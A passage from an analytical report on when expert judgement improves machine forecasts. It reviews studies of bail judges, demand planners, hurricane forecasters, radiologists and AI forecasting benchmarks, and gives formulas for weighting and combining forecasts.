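About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6. It depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, which is only slightly below the 15.9% observed among those the judges released. By these figures, releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate but increase the number of people committing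 misconduct. Judges released 83% of defendants, so a rate of 15.9% means about 13 people committing misconduct per 100 arrested, compared with about 15 if everyone were released.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether their results arose because judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. They repeated the analysis with missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, and the results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same underlying risk.

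These tests make it unlikely that other aims explain most of the judges' poor results, at least for bail in this city. The tests do not apply to sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge, because judges there may lawfully pursue several aims at once.

The results also differ from those in Dane County, where the judge did better than the formula, but the studies used different counties, formulas and comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail for more than a third of defendants. Angelova and colleagues ignored the city's cut-off and tested only how the formula ranked defendants. Both results could be right, because a formula can rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse advice if its cut-off is too strict.

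### Judges who improve on the algorithm

About 10% of the city's judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and used the facts in the score in much the same way. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the score leaves out. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

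The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warning signs that pretrial officers had recorded. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that arrest was not evidence about these defendants.

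Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the more accurate group. No other characteristic in the study, including years on the bench, predicted accuracy. The study tested several characteristics in only 62 judges, so the law enforcement result would be a poor basis for choosing who should hear bail cases.

Judges may learn little from experience because they see only some of their mistakes. They can learn that someone they released was arrested again, but they never learn that detaining someone was unnecessary. The physicians who tested an invented treatment had a similar problem with the patients they treated. Pilots usually learn much sooner whether an alarm was real.

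Judges also respond to advice differently from the pilots who all shut down a healthy engine after a false warning. In the city and in Dane County, judges rejected about half of the recommendations for the harsher decision and about one in nine of those for the more lenient one. Kentucky's judges often resisted lenient advice instead. Judges may stay close to their usual release rates, whether the machine recommends the harsher or the more lenient decision. That would explain both patterns, and also why cash bail in Dane County remained at about a quarter of cases when the judge could see the PSA.

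A defendant's outcome depends partly on which judge hears the case. Among the city's judges with the same release rate, the share of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct varied widely. The accurate and inaccurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court cannot identify the better ones by counting overrides.

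## What professional forecasters do with machine forecasts

Forecasters can see where a hurricane comes ashore whatever they predicted, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns how that person would have behaved after release. An office that records the machine forecast, the forecaster's final version and the outcome can therefore check whether each of the forecaster's changes improved the forecast. Many companies have such records for their sales forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center reviews its forecasts after each season. Researchers studying forecasts of political and economic events have relied more on experiments.

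### Demand planners

A demand planner predicts how many units of each product customers will buy, so the company can make or order the right quantity. Software produces a first forecast, usually by projecting past sales forward. The planner then adjusts it by hand for things past sales don't reflect, such as a coming promotion.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the planners' changes to the machine forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

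An earlier version of the work, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose planners changed about one in ten of the weekly forecasts. The errors below are percentages of actual sales:

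| Planners' change | Median error of the machine forecast | Median error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a minority of them were very bad. The retailer's upward changes doubled the median error. Fildes and colleagues noticed that the retailer's staff often confused forecasting sales with deciding how much to stock. A shop that wants to avoid running out may sensibly order more than it expects to sell, so some of this error probably reflects caution rather than poor judgement.

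When the researchers simulated a ban on the smaller half of all changes at the manufacturers, accuracy generally did not improve. Large upward mistakes had caused most of the damage, and many of the small downward changes had been useful. Small changes may still do harm because planners make them on weak evidence. The smaller upward changes went in the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger ones.

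Later studies found the same difference between upward and downward changes. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. The reanalysis found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them intervene. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

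*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts for a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. On average, planners' changes to the forecasts did not improve accuracy. Planners made many large upward changes, which were often inaccurate, and fewer large downward changes, which were generally more accurate.

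### Accuracy and profit

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops that measured both accuracy and profit. They compared products whose stock an algorithm managed alone with products for which merchants could override the algorithm's forecasts. Overrides raised profit by an average of 4.92%.

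The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For the 521 products in their growth phase, the mean squared error of the forecasts was about 60% lower where merchants could intervene. For the established products, 97% of the total, the error was almost exactly the same either way. Merchants plausibly knew things about the newer products that a short sales history could not show.

Kesavan and colleagues also estimated that the 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain in profit. Overrides reduced profit on some of the low-margin products. Yet among established products, merchants overrode the forecasts for low-margin products almost as often as for high-margin ones (79% versus 82%).

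These results are compatible with the European retailer's, because a planner who doesn't improve millions of daily supermarket forecasts could still greatly improve a few hundred forecasts for new or valuable products. More accurate forecasts also don't always improve business results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also reduced sales.

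*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail. As Chakravorti and colleagues summarise it, the AI did best alone when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period, while human involvement helped in more stable conditions and over longer periods. This is evidence against the idea that people help most where the future is most uncertain. A planner does not gain useful knowledge just because the future is uncertain, and laboratory studies have found that people see false patterns in random fluctuations.

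### Weather forecasters

A hurricane forecaster starts with predicted tracks from many models. The traditional ones, called dynamical models, solve equations that describe the atmosphere. Consensus models blend several of these and correct for their known biases. The forecaster compares the tracks and draws up the official forecast.

This work improved accuracy as long as no single model was clearly better than the rest. In its review of the 2025 season, quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), the Hurricane Center reported that official forecasts "generally outperformed most dynamical and consensus models". The exception was an AI model from Google DeepMind, trained on decades of past weather. According to the Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026), it slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts between 12 and 72 hours ahead and matched the Center on storm strength.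 The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports that it also beat the official track forecasts in the eastern Pacific between 48 and 120 hours ahead.

The model was ahead again the next season. By September 2026 it had beaten the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

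The Center began using the DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025, so its forecasters could see the model's more accurate track when they made their own. On average, their departures from it made the forecast worse. This looks like under-reliance, but it would have been hard to avoid that year, because new models usually take years to refine and nobody could have known in advance that this one would do so well.

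Blending models is also normally a good idea. Suppose that the best model's forecasts of where storms will cross the coast miss by a typical 100 km, and a blend of the other models misses by 130 km. If r is the correlation between the two errors, a forecaster who aims halfway between them will have this typical error:

Typical error = √((100² + 130² + 2r × 100 × 130) ÷ 4)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the halfway forecast has an error of 82 km, which is smaller than the best model's. But weather models use many of the same observations, and their errors tend to be correlated. When r is above about 0.5, the halfway forecast is worse than the best model alone. The 2026 results therefore suggest that forecasters gave the DeepMind model too little weight, or that the other models contained little additional information.

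Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle. A forecaster who averaged the two predictions would have put the storm too far west. One storm proves little, and the AI model could be wrong about a future one.

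These comparisons cover only the path and strength of storms. Forecasters also have to decide which stretches of coast to warn and how to explain the danger, so they may still be needed even when they can no longer improve the predicted track. The title of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) indicates that people still make the final decisions.

### Forecasters of political and economic events

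Political and economic questions often lack the long, regular records that weather models and sales software use, but a language model can still offer a forecast. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether help from a language model makes people more accurate. Their 991 participants were recruited online and were not professional forecasters. In November 2023 they forecast six numbers, each for either the end of December or the whole of December, including the rouble's exchange rate and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea.

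Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time but much weaker than current ones. One group's version was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other group's to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

Participants who used the good assistant had average errors 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the biased one had average errors 28% lower. Yet the biased assistant's own forecasts were less accurate than the good assistant's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated it by 20%.

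One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), distorted the comparison. Many participants may have entered Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, while the biased assistant's users gave far higher numbers that happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the good assistant's advantage needs confirmation.

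Even after that correction, the biased assistant reduced the mean error, but it nearly doubled the median error. On the remaining five questions, the groups' median errors averaged 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant, on a scale that makes the questions comparable. The biased assistant may have kept some people from making absurd guesses, which dominate a mean, while pulling sensible guessers towards a wrong number. Professional forecasters seldom make absurd guesses about their own subject, so such an assistant would probably harm their forecasts more than it helped.

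Every participant in the experiment had a chatbot, and none recorded a forecast before consulting it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the assistants changed people's forecasts, or whether either assistant was better than no help. Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants, but they measured skill with only a few short questions.

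### Three ways of using a model in Berkeley

People may use the same assistant very differently. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and split them into 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events, and each member then entered a probability.

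Ming sorted the people with AI into three styles after watching how they worked. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it, exploring what might upset the forecast while the model supplied the data. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were as follows:

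| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's own probabilities | – | 0.035 |

Validators scored worse than 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 50% every time. The Cyborgs' average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or beat it. The Cyborgs had a lower average error than any of the four models, whose scores ranged from 0.046 to 0.071.

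The styles are a poor basis for advice on how to work with a model. The study did not randomly assign people to them, and the Cyborgs also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, so they might have forecast well in any style. There were only nine Cyborgs and nine Validators, and their forecasts were not fully independent because people in the same team heard the same discussion. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger replication.

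Some of the data are also odd. Automators did worse than the weakest of the four models, which would be hard to do by simply copying the answers. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, but an average of squares cannot be negative, so there must have been an error in recording or calculating that score.

The comparison between teams with and without AI does not depend on the styles. The 42 people with AI had an average Brier score of about 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of those without it and far worse than the models alone. The physicians in Goh's study also gained little from a model that was more accurate than they were.

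### Rejecting algorithms and preferring them

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other about whether people undervalue machine forecasts. Dietvorst's participants avoided a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This happened when they estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, and when they forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

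Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing it with other people, whereas Dietvorst's had often seen it fail, and many had to choose between the model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the choice they are given. Someone who moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, but only 30% of the way towards another person's, prefers the algorithm as an adviser. They still give their own estimate the most weight, and might keep it if, like Dietvorst's participants, they had to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's. People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts.

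Professional forecasters are more likely to rely too little on their software because they have usually seen it fail many times and the alternative is their own judgement. In Logg's last experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Experts may be slow to take advice from anyone, so the result does not necessarily mean that they disliked machines.

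In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how people react to a machine's errors at work. They combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when these came from an AI system. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

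The planners made smaller changes to the system's forecasts as those forecasts improved. They did not abandon it for good, as a one-off choice in a laboratory might suggest. In the laboratory, the "AI" label alone made no significant difference, but the retailer's planners made larger changes to the AI forecasts than to the old model's. The field data came from a natural experiment, as McKinley and colleagues note, and unfamiliar software may explain some of the difference at the retailer.

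### Slow and ambiguous feedback

A hurricane forecaster waits up to five days to learn whether a forecast was right, and a political forecaster may wait years. By then the forecaster may have forgotten why they overrode the machine, and a new version may have replaced it.

Because a probability can also be wrong by degrees, a forecaster learns little from a single outcome. Suppose a machine gives an event a 70% chance, the forecaster raises it to 80%, and such events happen 70% of the time. When the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the machine's is 0.09. When it doesn't, the forecaster's error is 0.64 and the machine's is 0.49. The forecaster beats the machine in seven cases out of ten but has a worse average score, 0.22 against 0.21. It would take more than 300 such forecasts to distinguish this difference clearly from chance. A forecaster who remembers individual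 cases could easily conclude that overriding the machine improves the forecasts.

Forecasters often have no independent way to check a machine forecast before the outcome is known. A language model can explain its forecast, which may seem to give them something to check, but Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent chain of reasoning may not support the model's conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect while the outcome is unknown.

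Demand planners get feedback sooner, within a week or a month in the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, but the planners there made little use of it. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes were in the wrong direction, rising to 43% when the previous change had also been in the wrong direction. The software gave planners no reliable measure of whether their changes had helped. Three of the four systems let planners record their reasons for a change, but the planners could not explain past changes from their notes when the researchers asked.

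## Deciding whether the expert's judgement should count, and with what weight

Demand planners, hurricane forecasters and bail judges have all made good machine forecasts worse by departing from them. An organisation that has a good machine forecast should therefore find out whether it still needs an expert's forecast.

Deciding whether the expert's judgement should count, and how much, requires scores for the expert alone, the machine alone, and the expert with the machine on the same cases. A hospital could have radiologists read 200 old scans without the program, have them read the scans again with it some weeks later, and also run the program by itself. The same records also give a fourth score, for the average of the expert's unaided forecast and the machine's. If this average scores better than the expert who has seen the machine's forecast, the expert knows something useful but combines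 it badly with the machine's advice.

Many evaluations compare only the expert's work with and without the machine, so they can't show whether the expert improves on the machine alone. In Goh's trial with complex cases, access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, yet GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who used it.

An organisation may have to keep the expert anyway, because the law requires a person to decide or because someone has to explain the decision to a patient. It should still know how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

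### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different measures, so the results were converted to standard deviations. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, person or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

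Whether pairing a person with an AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

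The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when choosing among fixed options, as in a yes-or-no forecast. They gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The losses are therefore evidence about how people weigh advice in their heads. A calculated average might do better. With the right weights, it cannot do worse in the long run than the better forecaster, because that forecaster could get all the weight.

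The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the results. The October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. The researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have made errors in the others.

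One encouraging result from 2024 may no longer hold. In the newer studies, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. In both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular clinic or forecasting office, which is the best reason for an organisation to test its own experts.

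### Radiologists who misjudge the machine's evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without further patient information. On average, the patient information improved their performance but the AI predictions did not.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists. Their yes-or-no findings agreed with those of an expert panel 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. The less accurate radiologists gained more from AI. Among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more, perhaps because doctors have to know how reliable their own reading is before they can weigh it against the AI's. This is a correlation, so the study cannot show that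 training doctors to judge their own accuracy would help.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing gain to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its own experiment with these data and also reports neglect of AI advice.

Suppose that half of the patients in a group have pneumonia, and that a radiologist and a program each put one patient's chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their estimates are based on unrelated evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both are based on the same shadow on the same image, the program's estimate adds nothing and the right figure is still 80%. In that case, a radiologist who assumes the two estimates are independent will be too sure of the diagnosis.

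Giving the program too little weight does harm when the program disagrees with the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance at 80% and the program puts it at 20%. If their evidence is independent and equally good, the two cancel out and the right figure is 50%. A radiologist who counts the program's evidence at half its strength will only come down to 67%. Because the mistakes matter in different cases, nobody should expect them to offset each other.

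Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best arrangement gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. Alternatively, if the expert and the machine both give numerical forecasts, a formula can combine the two.

### The expert's best weight

The right weight depends on how accurate the expert and the machine are and on how similar their errors are. Let M be the machine's typical error, E the expert's typical error (both as standard deviations), and r the correlation between the errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated. If r is 1, they always rise and fall together. The expert's weight w that makes the combined error as small as possible is:

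w = (M² − r × M × E) ÷ (M² + E² − 2 × r × M × E)

The machine gets the rest of the weight, 1 − w.

Suppose a program predicts a hospital's daily admissions with a typical error of 10 patients, and an experienced ward manager's typical error is 14. If their errors correlate at 0.2, the best weight for the manager's forecast is (100 − 28) ÷ (100 + 196 − 56) = 72 ÷ 240 = 0.30. If the program predicts 100 patients and the manager 120, the combined forecast is 106.

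| Correlation between the errors | Error of a plain average | Manager's best weight | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 0.34 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 9.4 | 0.30 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.19 | 9.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The program alone has an error of 10. At a correlation of 0.2, including the manager's forecast reduces the error, even with a plain average, although the manager is much less accurate than the program. At 0.7, a plain average is clearly worse than the program alone, and the manager should get almost no weight. In this example, a plain average helps only if the correlation is below about 0.37. Above a correlation of M ÷ E, here 0.71, the manager's best weight is negative, and the hospital should normally use the program alone.

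An expert's value in a combined forecast therefore depends as much on making different mistakes from the program's as on making few. A second manager with a typical error of 12, whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the program's, would get a weight of 0.08 and leave the combined error at about 10. The hospital would do better to keep the first manager, who is less accurate but may have information from local care homes that the program lacks.

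The formula assumes that neither forecaster's predictions are too high or too low on average. If the manager overestimates by 5 patients on average, the hospital should subtract 5 from the manager's forecast before combining the two. Fildes and colleagues found that demand planners were too optimistic when they raised a forecast, so this correction will often matter.

The hospital also has to estimate the correlation from past cases. If 50 days give a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.45, and the manager's best weight could be from 0.22 to 0.35. But the error changes little with the exact weight. Giving the manager a weight of 0.25 would produce an error between 8.3 and 10.3 at all the correlations in the table, never more than 0.3 above the best possible. A hospital with few records can use a round figure and refine it later.

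The correlation between the manager's errors and the program's has to come from forecasts the manager made without seeing the program's number, because seeing it first makes the two sets of errors more alike.

### How similar the errors are

Different forecasting systems can make highly correlated errors. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The outcomes were already known, but the prompt did not include them. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the questions where this seemed likely.

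Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But errors on yes-or-no questions are highly correlated even without shared mistakes, because the outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose that events of some kind happen half the time, and that one forecaster always gives them a 40% chance and another always 60%. Both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated although the forecasters always disagree. The contrast with people is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions.

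Averaging the three models' forecasts would still have helped a little. Claude had the best Brier score, 0.161, and the reported scores and correlations imply that the average would have scored about 0.150. That is a useful gain for two more queries, though still far from the Metaculus community's 0.084. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging cannot remove this shared error, but an office that has noticed it can subtract it from the forecasts.

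If many experts consult the same few models, the experts' errors may become more alike, and a group of experts would then be worth less than it seems. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the models had no significant influence once Spiro accounted for the forecasts' movement towards the actual outcome (p = 0.36).

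This is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months and few forecasters can have been using it regularly.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The models in Spiro's study are old, and AI forecasts have improved greatly since. By July 2026, the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting websites and prediction markets. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable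 from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is good, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

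Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well on market questions by copying the market price, which ForecastBench gives them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) notes that the superforecasters had the price too, and tests which entries improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none scored significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71. The models given the price would therefore have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

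An organisation that buys a forecasting system because of its ForecastBench ranking should check how the system performs on questions that have no market price. The market price in ForecastBench plays the same role as a machine forecast in an office. Any person or machine that has the price should be scored on how much they improve on it.

Metaculus compares AI with people who forecast at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935), but it does not prove the teams equal either, because the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. The professionals had led by about 18 and 20 points in the first two quarters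 of 2025, so the bots have closed most or all of a large gap.

Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In a separate public contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

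People may keep an advantage over AI on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did much worse on these than on ordinary questions in tests about a year earlier. According to Alexander, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they are preparing a better test. Governments and companies ask many such questions because they want to know what will happen under each option.

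For ordinary questions about public events, an organisation can no longer assume that its experts are more accurate than the best AI systems, especially as few experts forecast as well as superforecasters. When an expert and a machine are equally accurate, there is good reason to use both. If each has a typical error of 10, a plain average of their forecasts has an error of 7.7 when their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 9.2 when the correlation is 0.7. The correlation is likely to be lower for an expert with unpublished information, such as a diplomat or a company's own sales manager, than for someone who reads the same news as the machine.

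### Averaging more than two forecasts

Evidence on larger groups of forecasters seems to conflict. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the combined forecasts of several language models, a "silicon crowd", rivalled those of elite groups of people. In the paper's own tournament, however, combined forecasts were no better than those of the best model.

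The tournament used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more, while three investors with business degrees ranked the whole set. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best person. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the human rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither crowds nor teams of people and AI beat the model.

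This is unsurprising given the combination formula, which gives the other forecasters little weight when one is far better. But nobody knew before the tournament that Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first. With only 30 projects, its correlation of 0.74 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so some of its lead over other strong models may be luck. An average can be less accurate than the best member of a group and still be a better choice than a member picked in advance. The result is stronger evidence against giving the managers' forecasts much weight than against averaging several good models.

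Averaging also helps less when forecasters make similar errors. If ten models each have a typical error of 10 and their errors have correlations of 0.77, their average has an error of 8.9, and adding more models like them would never bring it below 8.8. Ten forecasters with the same typical error but correlations of 0.2 would reach 5.3. An office with three good language models would therefore usually gain more from adding one well-informed person, or a model that uses different data, than from adding a fourth language model.

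Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, the team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. Wilson found that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. An office should use past scores to choose a few good forecasters before it averages their forecasts.

Language models also have trouble weighing forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents research a question separately. When the team asked a language model to read all the agents' forecasts and choose a final figure, its figure was much less accurate than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The team got better results by having another agent look for points of disagreement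 and search for facts that would settle them. A chairperson who has to reconcile several experts could do the same.

A less accurate forecaster can still be worth including. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. A company that only compared the system with the price could have rejected it by mistake.

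### Dividing the cases

An organisation can decide in advance which cases the expert will handle, instead of combining two forecasts for every case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and only those with the highest scores had the usual two readers. This reduced reading work by 44%, as one would expect if about 12% of the mammograms had two readers and the rest had one.

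AI-supported reading also detected more cancers, probably because of the information radiologists got from the AI about each image. The division of cases is an unlikely explanation, since no woman in the AI group had more readings than she would have had under the standard procedure. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hospital can concentrate its radiologists' time on the riskiest cases without losing accuracy. It did not test leaving cases to the AI alone, which Agarwal and colleagues propose.

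That step can raise accuracy as well as save time if the machine and the expert do well on different cases. Suppose that a program is confident about 700 of 1,000 scans:

| | 700 scans where the program is confident | 300 other scans | All 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 686 (98%) | 225 (75%) | 911 |
| Expert right | 630 (90%) | 255 (85%) | 885 |
| Program decides the 700, expert the 300 | 686 | 255 | 941 |

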